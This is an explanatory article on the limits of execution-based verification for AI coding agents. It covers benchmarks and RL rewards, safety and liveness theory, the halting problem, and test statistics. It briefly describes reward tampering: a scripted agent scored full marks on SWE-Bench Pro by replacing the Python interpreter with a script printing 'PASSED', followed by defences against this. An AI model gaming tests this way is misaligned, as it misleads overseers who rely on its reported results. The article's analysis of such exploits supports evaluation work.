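# What running code cannot verify in the work of AI coding agents

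## How code agents learn from running their code

A code agent is a language model that writes and edits code, runs commands, and revises its work based on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The agent runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, where a faulty program can do little harm. Each run produces execution feedback, such as test results, printed output, crashes, and timeouts. This feedback is most of the evidence an agent has when it judges its own work.

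Running code gives an agent feedback only on the runs that took place. People who depend on software usually also need it to halt on every input, keep making progress, prevent its threads from interfering with one another, have no vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit, and stay within its time and memory limits as the workload grows. These requirements also apply to runs that nobody has made yet, so an agent can test its code diligently and still be wrong about whether the code meets them.

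### The loop

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on engineering simulation code, describes an agent that can only run Python code in a fresh sandbox or submit its answer. The prompt includes instructions to write the function, write and run tests for it, and revise the code when something fails. After each run, the model reads the output and the exit code, a number that is zero by convention when a program ends without an error. The harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, accepts a submission only if the most recent run returned zero, and a separate benchmark then grades the function. The harness's requirement is easy to meet, since a script that calls the function once and checks nothing also returns zero.

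Agents that repair real repositories go through the same steps with more tools. In the setup that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the agent types shell commands inside a container with no network connection. It edits files, runs the tests, and reads the output, the error messages, the test logs and the list of its own changes. It repeats these steps until it submits.

Some code agents revise their code until it passes the tests, then stop checking it. *ExecCritic* (2026) allows at most five rounds of revision. Its controller distinguishes real test failures from runs that were invalid for operational reasons, and after the first valid pass it ends the repair and submits the code automatically. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) identifies passing and failing tests as the most common type of execution feedback. One system it covers, AgentCoder, also stops when every test passes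 or after five iterations.

Running their code helps agents solve tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of runs by three open-weight models and found that runs with testing after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with language, run length and tooling held constant. Because the comparison comes from logs, part of the gap may reflect runs that were going well anyway.

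How much an agent gains from running its code depends on where its tests come from. Every test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run's result counts as correct. In *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-235B ten rounds to write code, run it and revise it from a test report. On BigCodeBenchHard, a set of 148 tasks that call on many outside libraries, the model reached 63.8% when the reports came from the tests later used to grade it. When it wrote its own tests, it reached 33.1%, no better than its first attempt. On a set of LeetCode puzzles, its own tests worked almost as well as the official ones, and accuracy rose from about 25% to 72%.

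Unlike the library tasks, the puzzles come with sample inputs and outputs in the task description. Menet and colleagues argue that an agent can run code to learn how a library behaves, but not to settle what an ambiguous request meant. In a follow-up that supports this, they added a description of the official tests, with examples where possible, to a set of quantum-programming tasks, and the gain from feedback grew from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

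### Benchmarks, rewards and the choice among attempts

The result of running code, which guides an agent through a task, is also used to rank models, train them, and choose among an agent's attempts at the same task.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this type. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but does not see the tests. To solve the problem, its code must pass every test, both the ones that failed on the old code and the ones that already passed.

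These oracles can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-screened subset of SWE-bench, and found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation when its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

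Tests that pass bad code are the more worrying error, because nothing in the loop reveals them. Dan and colleagues, who repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, discarded 33 for insufficient tests. One task was to add a cache layer, but its tests covered only the error paths, so they passed a lookup function that always returned false and a store function that did nothing. The best agent now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Agents have become very good at passing hidden tests of this kind, so the open question is what such tests don't check.

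In training, the result of running the code becomes a reward. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a key method for building software agents. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports that the agent DeepSWE learned from tests alone. Its reward was 1 if every selected test passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Two hundred training steps raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 23% to 42%. This kind of reward goes to any code that passes, even when the tests are weak.

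Training on test results can also reward tampering. Dan and colleagues showed that under the original SWE-Bench Pro grader, a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". They now grade each patch in a clean container. For training, *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering the agent's commands, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) hides the repository's history during the run and puts the network controls where the agent cannot modify them.

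The third use is selecting from several attempts at the same problem. Jain had an agent make 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time, while 64.4% of problems had at least one correct attempt. To choose an attempt without using the official tests, Jain had a second model write ten new tests per problem. The selector set aside any attempt that passed fewer of the repository's existing tests than the best attempt did, then chose the one that passed the most new tests. This method chose a correct attempt for 43.7% of problems. Adding a model that judged the attempts by reading them, without running anything, raised that to 51.0%.

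The remaining gap exists because, for most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many tests never reproduced the bug, and many failed even on the correct solution.

### What a sandbox records and what it fixes in advance

A sandbox can record a program's output, exit code, running time and memory use, and whether it crashed. Before the run starts, someone has to choose the inputs, the machine, the other load on that machine, the number of threads and the time limit, so a pass applies only under those conditions.

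The way a grader runs tests can change the verdict on the same code. In the original SWE-Bench Pro grader, a Python test runner on an automatic setting started up to 128 workers for small test files and crashed before running any tests. Dan and colleagues capped the number of workers at four. On 253 other tasks, they removed timeouts and memory failures by testing only the relevant packages instead of the whole repository. These repairs are sensible, but they also make the test conditions less demanding.

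ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, under six resource settings. From the strictest setting to no cap, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Under the strictest setting, a brief spike in memory use could kill a container. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

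The time limit deserves separate attention, because a timeout is a single verdict for three different faults. Take a sandbox that stops every program after ten minutes, and give it these three:

- A loop starts with x at 0, adds 3 each time, and ends when x equals 10. The value goes from 9 to 12 and the loop never ends.
- One thread holds lock A and waits for lock B, while another holds B and waits for A. Neither can continue. This is a deadlock.
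- A correct program compares every pair among a million records. At a hundred million comparisons a second, it needs about an hour and twenty minutes.

The sandbox reports the same timeout whether a program is stuck in an endless loop, deadlocked or just slow. The endless loop needs a new loop condition, the deadlock needs a fixed order for taking locks, and the slow program needs a better algorithm. Processor use can help identify a deadlock, since a deadlocked program sits idle while the other two keep a core busy, but an idle program may only be waiting for a slow network. Processor use does not distinguish the endless loop from the slow program. The slow program will finish if the time limit is raised enough, but the endless loop will time out under any limit.

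Often the feedback doesn't show the agent why its code failed. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tests models that revise their code from one line of feedback, such as "Time Limit Exceeded at testcase 6" and a score. The model has to guess the cause and can submit up to eight more times.

Correct programs sometimes fail because the limits on a run are too tight. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists eight tasks that allowed too little processor capacity, memory or time for valid approaches, including the reference solutions, to finish consistently. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives the agent eight hours on every task, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. DeepSWE's training limit is five minutes, while the official evaluator allows thirty, so a correct patch whose tests take ten minutes earns nothing in training but passes the benchmark. Jain accepts a few such false timeouts because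 the shorter limit cuts the resources each run needs about sixfold.

### A download worker that passes its tests

The program below is an invented example of code an agent could plausibly write. In it, several worker threads take download jobs from a queue, fetch each file and save it.

```
jobs      = a priority queue that threads can safely share
seen      = an empty list          # only the main thread uses it
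completed = 0                      # every worker updates it

submit(job):                       # the main thread calls this
    if job.name is not in seen:
        append job.name to seen
        put job into jobs

worker():                          # several threads run this at once
    loop:
        job = take the most urgent job from jobs   # waits if empty
        if job is STOP: return     # one per worker, lowest urgency
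        repeat:
            reply = fetch(job.url) # approved hosts, 10-second limit
        until reply.ok
        write reply.body to the file "downloads/" + job.name
        completed = completed + 1
```

The agent also writes five tests, which use a small test server. The first checks that a file arrives with the right contents, and the second that a retry succeeds after the server fails once. The third checks that a name the main thread submits twice produces only one download, and the fourth that an urgent job goes ahead of an ordinary one. The fifth checks that the counter reads 20 after four workers finish twenty jobs. Every line of the program runs at least once, and all five tests pass within a second or so. The agent then submits the program, which has five flaws.

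The *endless retry* is in the inner loop. Each fetch times out after ten seconds, but nothing limits the number of fetches. The test server fails once and then recovers, but if a real server has deleted the file, `reply.ok` never becomes true and the worker requests the file forever.

The *lost update* happens in the last line, which reads the counter, adds one, and writes the result back as three separate steps, though it looks like one. If two workers both read 7 before either writes, both write 8, and one finished job isn't counted. With twenty short jobs, the workers rarely overlap this way, so the test passes nearly every time.

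The *starved job* comes from the queue. Workers always take the most urgent job, so an ordinary one can wait forever if urgent jobs keep arriving as fast as the workers finish them. No loop is stuck and no thread is blocked. Every download that starts may succeed. In the test the main thread stops submitting, the queue drains, and the ordinary job gets its turn. (In the terms that logicians use, the lost update breaks a safety property and the starved job a liveness property.)

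The *escaping file name* bug is in the line that writes the file. Whoever submits a job chooses its name, and the tests use names like `report.pdf`. A job named `../settings.conf` makes the worker write outside the downloads folder and overwrite a file that may control the rest of the system.

The *quadratic scan* is in `submit`, which checks each new name against the list of earlier names, one by one. For n different names, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so twenty jobs need 190 and a hundred thousand need about five billion. The program still gives the right answer. A test of the larger size with a short time limit would time out, and so would a test of the endless retry.

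## What logic says a finite run can settle

The download worker's tests miss all five of its flaws, but for different reasons. One run with a hostile file name would expose the escaping path, but no finite run would prove that an ordinary job waits forever, because a worker might take that job next. Computer scientists defined this difference precisely in the 1980s, and their definitions can be applied to the sandbox results for each requirement.

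### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states that one run of a program passes through. Each state holds everything relevant about the program at one moment, such as the values of its variables, the contents of its queue and the line each thread has reached. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever if a run ends. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

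A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, any trace that breaks the property contains a point beyond repair, after which every possible continuation leaves the trace outside the set. Write σ for an infinite trace, σᵢ for its first i states and β for an infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

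A finite part of one run is therefore enough to show a violation. Once the worker has overwritten `../settings.conf`, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable. Alpern and Schneider's examples include freedom from deadlock and partial correctness, which means the program never ends with a wrong answer.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β for which αβ ∈ P. Termination and freedom from starvation are examples. If an ordinary job has waited for a week, a worker could still take it next, so the wait does not prove that freedom from starvation has been violated.

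The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that this particular program could never produce. The definition therefore takes the position of an observer who sees only the states, not the code. Such an observer doesn't know that the loop has no exit, which someone who reads the line `while true` does know. An agent that has only a log is in the observer's position.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Every submitted job ends up as a correct file" forbids wrong files and requires that a file arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside S. Any trace in both S and L is in P, because P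 is the only part of S that L contains. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S, so they are in L.

The theorem splits "the program ends with the right answer" into a safety half, "it never ends with a wrong answer", and a liveness half, "it ends". A failed assertion refutes the safety half, but no finite log can refute the liveness half. The two halves are also proved differently. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), Alpern and Schneider linked proofs of safety to invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and that every step preserves, and proofs of liveness to quantities that cannot fall forever, such as ranking functions.

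A finite run can confirm some properties that it cannot refute. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the term "guarantee" for a property that a finite prefix can always confirm when it holds. Halting is a guarantee because a run that has stopped stays stopped. A run can therefore confirm that a program halts on the input it was given, but it cannot refute this. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute some other liveness properties. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of an event that must occur infinitely often. However many times the event has occurred, a monitor can't determine whether it will occur again.

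### What a time limit changes

If each state includes a clock reading, "the program halts within ten seconds" is a safety property, because once the clock passes ten seconds with the program still running, no continuation of the trace can satisfy it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, argued more generally that requiring something to happen "eventually" is a liveness requirement, while requiring it "within a certain time" behaves much more like safety.

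A sandbox with a time limit therefore always gives a verdict, but only on the bounded requirement. A timeout refutes "halts within ten seconds" for that input on that machine, but it doesn't show whether the program would have halted later.

People often want the bounded requirement itself. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, calls liveness "always an approximation to the property we really care about". He writes that people want a program to finish within 100 years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing, so they prove instead that it finishes eventually. That proof rules out infinite loops but sets no limit on how long the program takes.

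The loop that starts x at 0, adds 3 each time and stops when x equals 10 shows that a program can be certain to halt and still take too long to be useful. In Python, integers have no upper limit, so the loop never ends. In Java, integers wrap around when they overflow, so x eventually reaches 10. With 32-bit integers this takes about 2.9 billion steps, or three seconds at a billion steps a second. With 64-bit integers it takes about 390 years at the same speed.

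A checker can in principle settle any question about what a program does within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that there is no general shortcut, because any checker that is always right must use nearly that many steps on some programs.

Longer test runs don't settle whether a program is safe however long it runs, either. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program passes all its test runs, which range from ten steps to a million. It is safe at every length if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742.

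### Leaks that take two runs to show

Suppose a login page is meant to keep its list of accounts secret, but it answers "wrong password" when an account exists and "unknown user" when it doesn't. Each answer looks harmless on its own. The difference between them reveals which accounts exist, so no rule about single traces describes the leak.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extended the theory to cover such cases. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces that a program can produce. One example is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start to go on looking the same. A pair of finite traces can show a violation, so Clarkson and Schneider call it a 2-safety requirement. Other violations take more runs to detect. If a program stores a secret split into k shares and must never give out all of them,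 detecting a violation may take k runs.

An agent can test for a leak of this kind by running the program twice, with the same public input and different secrets, and comparing what an outsider would see. Verification tools can similarly join a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables and check an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works with k copies for any k-safety requirement.

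No finite set of runs can settle some hyperproperties. One example is the requirement that the mean response time across all runs be below one second. Enough quick runs, not yet observed, could offset any number of slow ones. Other examples are security policies that require only that each public observation be compatible with many possible secrets. If the observed runs don't show this compatibility, the runs that would show it may not have happened yet.

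Removing some of a program's possible behaviours can also break a hyperproperty, although it never breaks a safety or liveness property, since the remaining traces were all acceptable before. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It meets the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could already do, but it violates the policy because it leaks the secret every time.

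Pérez-Acle reaches a harsher conclusion: in his model, no procedure can confirm every leak, even with two runs to compare. He compares the complete output of both runs, so if one has published a value and the other has published nothing so far, nobody can tell whether the second has finished or is only slow. Clarkson and Schneider don't count this case as a difference, because they use a version of observational determinism that allows one output to be a cut-off copy of the other.

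### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A tool that also reads the code has more information than one that only watches runs, but what it can determine is still limited. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, recall Turing's 1936 proof that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. This is equivalent to the more familiar result about halting.

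The proof is by contradiction. Number all programs, and suppose a program D correctly determines, for every n, whether program n halts on input n. Write a program G that takes n, runs D on it, and loops forever if D outputs "halts" but stops if D outputs "does not halt". When G runs on its own number, D's output about it is wrong, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that never produces anything lacks the property, and a program q has it. For any program M, a new program can run M with its output hidden and then behave like q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so a tool that could always detect the property would also solve the halting problem. If the program that never produces anything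 has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

Running time needs its own proof, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) showed that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. (Turing machines are a simple mathematical model of a computer.) In one construction, a program given an input of length n simulates about n steps of another program, H. If H halts within those steps, the first program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops. If H halts after a billion steps, the first program's timings are linear for every input shorter than about a billion characters.

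These theorems rule out a procedure that gives a correct answer for every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program halts or never halts. The Busy Beaver Challenge showed this on a large scale with five-state Turing machines. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that are each built to recognise one kind of endless behaviour. These tools are possible because they can answer UNKNOWN as well as HALT or NONHALT.

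*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports a computer-checked proof that settles whether each of the 181,385,789 machines the project had to consider halts. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. For this one family, a finite run can therefore prove that a machine never halts, because any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after that many steps will run forever.

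Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could check every state. One gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this is impractical for whole programs, but it works for small models of them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys algorithms that check finite models even for information leaks.

A stronger language model doesn't remove the limit either. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a proposer, such as a trained model, generates candidate attacks on a program and a checker tries each one. Any attack the loop finds is real. But they prove that if the loop stops after a set number of tries and returns the answer that no attack exists, that answer is wrong for infinitely many programs, however good the proposer is. Better training lets the loop find more flaws in the same number of tries, but failing to find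 one still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

### Do proofs escape the limits on tests?

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, argues that tests have two limits. A test suite covers finitely many inputs, and tests, being computations, cannot decide what no algorithm can decide. The paper argues that proofs avoid both limits because a proof checker only has to check the proof supplied for a particular program, without deciding anything about programs in general.

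A single 64-bit input has finitely many values, though testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, whereas a short proof can cover every one.

Their argument about undecidability is weaker. A proof checker is also a computation, so being a computation can't be what limits tests. Tests also supply certificates, which Pérez-Acle defines as finite objects that a procedure can verify and always finish verifying. An input that crashes a program is a certificate because anyone can check it by running the program again. A failing run certifies that the program breaks a rule. The advantage of proofs is that they can certify claims about all runs, such as "this program never breaks the rule", which passing runs don't certify.

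Because halting is undecidable, no sound proof system can prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If one could, an algorithm could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, presented a Turing machine with 7,910 states. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot prove that it runs forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 215 states as of October 21, 2026. The 215-state machine goes through every possible proof from the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. Proving that it never halts would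 prove that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

For ordinary code, the obstacle to proving correctness is effort. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that a correct program can go unproved because the logic or its libraries are too weak, or because the search runs out of budget. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Verina, a set of 189 small tasks in the proof language Lean, and 142 of the programs it wrote passed the tests. The model proved 29 of those correct. For the other 113, it found neither a proof nor a counterexample in up to 50 attempts at each. These results reflect the search ability of one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and they don't show how many of the 113 programs were wrong.

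A proof also covers only what its specification states. A proof that the download worker saves the right bytes would not rule out a file name that escapes the intended directory, unless the specification also restricted where the worker may write.

### Eight requirements compared

The table shows how these definitions apply to eight common requirements when the program has no upper limit on the size or number of its inputs and the tester can see the full state, including which thread holds which lock.

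| Requirement | Could finitely many runs refute it? | Could finitely many runs confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program terminates on every input | No, unless a full state repeats in a deterministic program | No; a finished run confirms it only for that run's input |
| No job starves | No; a worker may take the waiting job next | No; a later job may wait forever |
| No deadlock | Yes, one run in which threads wait for one another in a circle | No; another interleaving may deadlock |
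| No data race | Yes, one run with a record of memory accesses and synchronisation | No; another interleaving or input may race |
| No path escape | Yes, one write outside the folder | No; another file name may escape |
| No information leak | Usually, with two runs that differ only in the secret and in what an outsider sees | No; another pair of runs may differ |
| Memory stays under a fixed cap | Yes, one run that exceeds the cap | No; a larger input may exceed it |
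| Running time is O(n log n) | No; some choice of constants fits any data | No; faster growth may begin beyond the largest input tried |

No requirement gets a "yes" in the last column, because each is a claim about every run the program could make. Running the code can verify such a claim only if the runs cover every possible case. For example, a deterministic function that takes one byte has 256 possible inputs, and an agent can try them all.

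The exception for termination applies only to deterministic programs. If such a program takes no outside input and returns to exactly the same full state, it will repeat what it did before forever. This conclusion relies on both the trace and the knowledge that the same state always leads to the same behavior.

Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues built a tool on this idea, described in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*. Jolt records the program's state at the start of each pass through a loop and reports an infinite loop if two consecutive passes start in the same state. It caught seven of eight infinite loops in real applications. The eighth changed its state on every pass, as the counting loop does in Python. A strict version of this test would also fail on the download worker's endless retry. The worker's own variables may repeat exactly, but the reply comes from a server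 outside the program and could change if someone restores the deleted file.

The entry for O(n log n) follows from the notation leaving its constants unspecified. Gajser defines a running time f(n) as O(g(n)) if there are constants k and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ k·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Anyone defending the claim can therefore choose the constants after seeing the data. The worker's quadratic scan needs about five billion comparisons for a hundred thousand names, which is within k·n log₂ n if k is about 3,010. If larger tests exceed that bound, a larger k can cover them too.

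Once someone fixes the constants, a test can refute the claim. Suppose the specification allows at most 50·n·log₂ n comparisons for every n ≥ 100. With a thousand different names, the limit is about 498,300, but `submit` makes 499,500 comparisons, so a test that counts them fails at that size.

### Three ways a flaw gets past tests

Some flaws get past tests because no finite run could show them. Examples are the starved job and, if the server might still recover, the endless retry. In such cases, an agent has to prove the requirement or replace it with a bounded one that a run can refute, such as "the worker gives up after five fetches" or "every job starts within an hour."

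Other flaws can show up in a run but seldom do. For example, the existing counter test can catch the lost update, but only in a run where two workers' updates collide. Repeating the test helps, and how much it helps depends on the probability of a collision in each run.

The remaining flaws get through because nobody wrote tests for them. The worker's tests never use a hostile file name, or submit a thousand names and count the comparisons. Official test suites have similar gaps. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the agent Codex received only a problem statement and one reference solution for each task. It found 589 wrong programs that the official tests had accepted, out of 20,375 submitted. Five agents together found 906.

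## What probability says many passing runs show

Suppose the download worker's lost update makes the counter test fail in one run in 10,000. A thousand runs would then most likely all pass despite the bug.

### From passing runs to a failure rate

Let ε be the probability that a program fails a single test, and suppose a tester draws each test independently from the same distribution of inputs and conditions. The program passes one test with probability 1 − ε, so it passes k tests in a row with probability

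(1 − ε)ᵏ.

Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a faulty program with a 0.0001 chance of failing each test (ε = 0.0001) passes all 1,000 tests about 90.5% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 tests (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999).

Solving the same equation for ε gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n tests all pass. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a thousand passes the bound is 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on how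 reliable such programs usually are.

A bound of 0.3% may be fine for a script that someone runs once a week, but it is far too high for aircraft controls, and testing cannot establish one that is low enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours. That allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. At that rate, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

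Passing runs are also evidence only about the version of the program that produced them. If test 900 fails and an agent repairs the fault, the 899 earlier passes belong to the old version, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Wright ask how many failure-free tests safety-critical software should have to pass after such a repair. An agent usually reruns the tests it already has. This is a good way to check whether the repair broke something, but those tests have helped shape the code and are no longer an independent sample.

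### What further testing would find

The rule of three uses only the number of passes, while the Good–Turing estimate also uses the paths the program took. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this estimate to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If each of n runs takes one path through the program, and f₁ of the paths occur exactly once, the estimated probability that the next run takes a new path is f₁/n. This is because when any run is compared with the others, its path is new only if it occurred once, which is true of f₁ of the n runs.

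*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate fell to 8 in ten million. No input had crashed the program. Böhme counts a crash as a new path, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a crash. The estimate can also help a tester decide when to stop, because it gives the expected wait for a new path, which had grown from a minute and a half to fifteen minutes.

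The estimate assumes independent inputs, but AFL makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the probability of hitting a given error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusts these estimators may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level she thinks she has already reached.

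With independent inputs, the estimate can instead be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. The hundredth run is the first to enter a rarely used part of the program, and it covers about a thousand new pieces at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that covered at least one piece no other run did. Three of the hundred runs qualify, so their estimate is 0.03. On real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth as large.

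### When the tests are not a random sample

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a test generator builds file names from letters and digits, it never produces `../settings.conf`, so ε is zero for the escaping file name. The code can then pass a billion tests and still have a flaw that an attacker can trigger every time. *STADS* states that its guarantees cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes the Good–Turing estimate for a narrower security claim, the probability that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed. That estimate does not cover an attacker who reads the worker's code and notices that it never checks `job.name`.

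Ordinary use can also differ from the tests. Littlewood and Wright's calculations are for operational testing, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as real use. An agent that has just written a new program has no record of real use to base such test cases on. Its runs may not be independent either, since repeated runs on one lightly loaded machine tend to produce similar thread timing.

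Hand-picked tests can do far better than the formula suggests. Amrollahi and colleagues recount that for nearly a decade, binary search in Java's standard library computed a midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2, and the sum overflowed on very large arrays. No number of small random arrays would have exposed this, but one search near the end of an array with a little over a billion elements would have. A tester who suspects a particular kind of bug can choose a test that raises its ε from almost zero to almost one. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this for known kinds of bug but point out that it doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought of. Ordinary tests can also catch many faulty programs. In their data on VeriBench, a set of 153 Lean tasks, the supplied tests rejected 61 of the programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote.

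### Wrong programs among those that pass

Agents often make several attempts and keep one that passes, and this calls for a different calculation. Suppose a share p of attempts is correct, correct attempts always pass, and a wrong one passes with probability q. Take 1,000 attempts with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. The 200 correct ones pass, and so do 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Of the 280 that pass, 29% are wrong. In general, the wrong share among passing attempts is

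(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Share of attempts that are correct (p) | Probability that a wrong attempt passes (q) | Wrong share among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.8% |

The tests are equally strict in the first three rows. A pass is good evidence that the program is correct when the agent usually gets such tasks right, but most passing programs are wrong when it rarely does.

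The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so retrying until a program passes makes a pass more likely but doesn't change the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this caps accuracy no matter how much computing power is used. They tested models of that time on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and checked the passing programs against a stricter test suite. Weaker models had more false passes, so even with unlimited tries, some of them could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

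Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty of between 0 and 8. With any penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If a task still has no passing program after several tries, it is probably hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more often wrong.

Real tests also reject some correct code, which raises the share of passing attempts that are wrong. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. If only 70% of correct attempts pass, the share in the example rises from 29% to 36%.

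The same arithmetic applies when developers use tests to choose training data, since some of the programs that pass will be wrong. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared filtering by unit tests with filtering by language models that judged programs without running them. In some settings, training on the programs the models chose worked as well or better.

### Agents that satisfy only the tests

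Researchers have measured false passes by adding tests to existing benchmarks and rechecking old solutions. Amrollahi and colleagues report that when the EvalPlus project added tests to HumanEval in 2023, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed failed the extended version. In 2025, UTBoost used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench and exposed 92 wrong patches.

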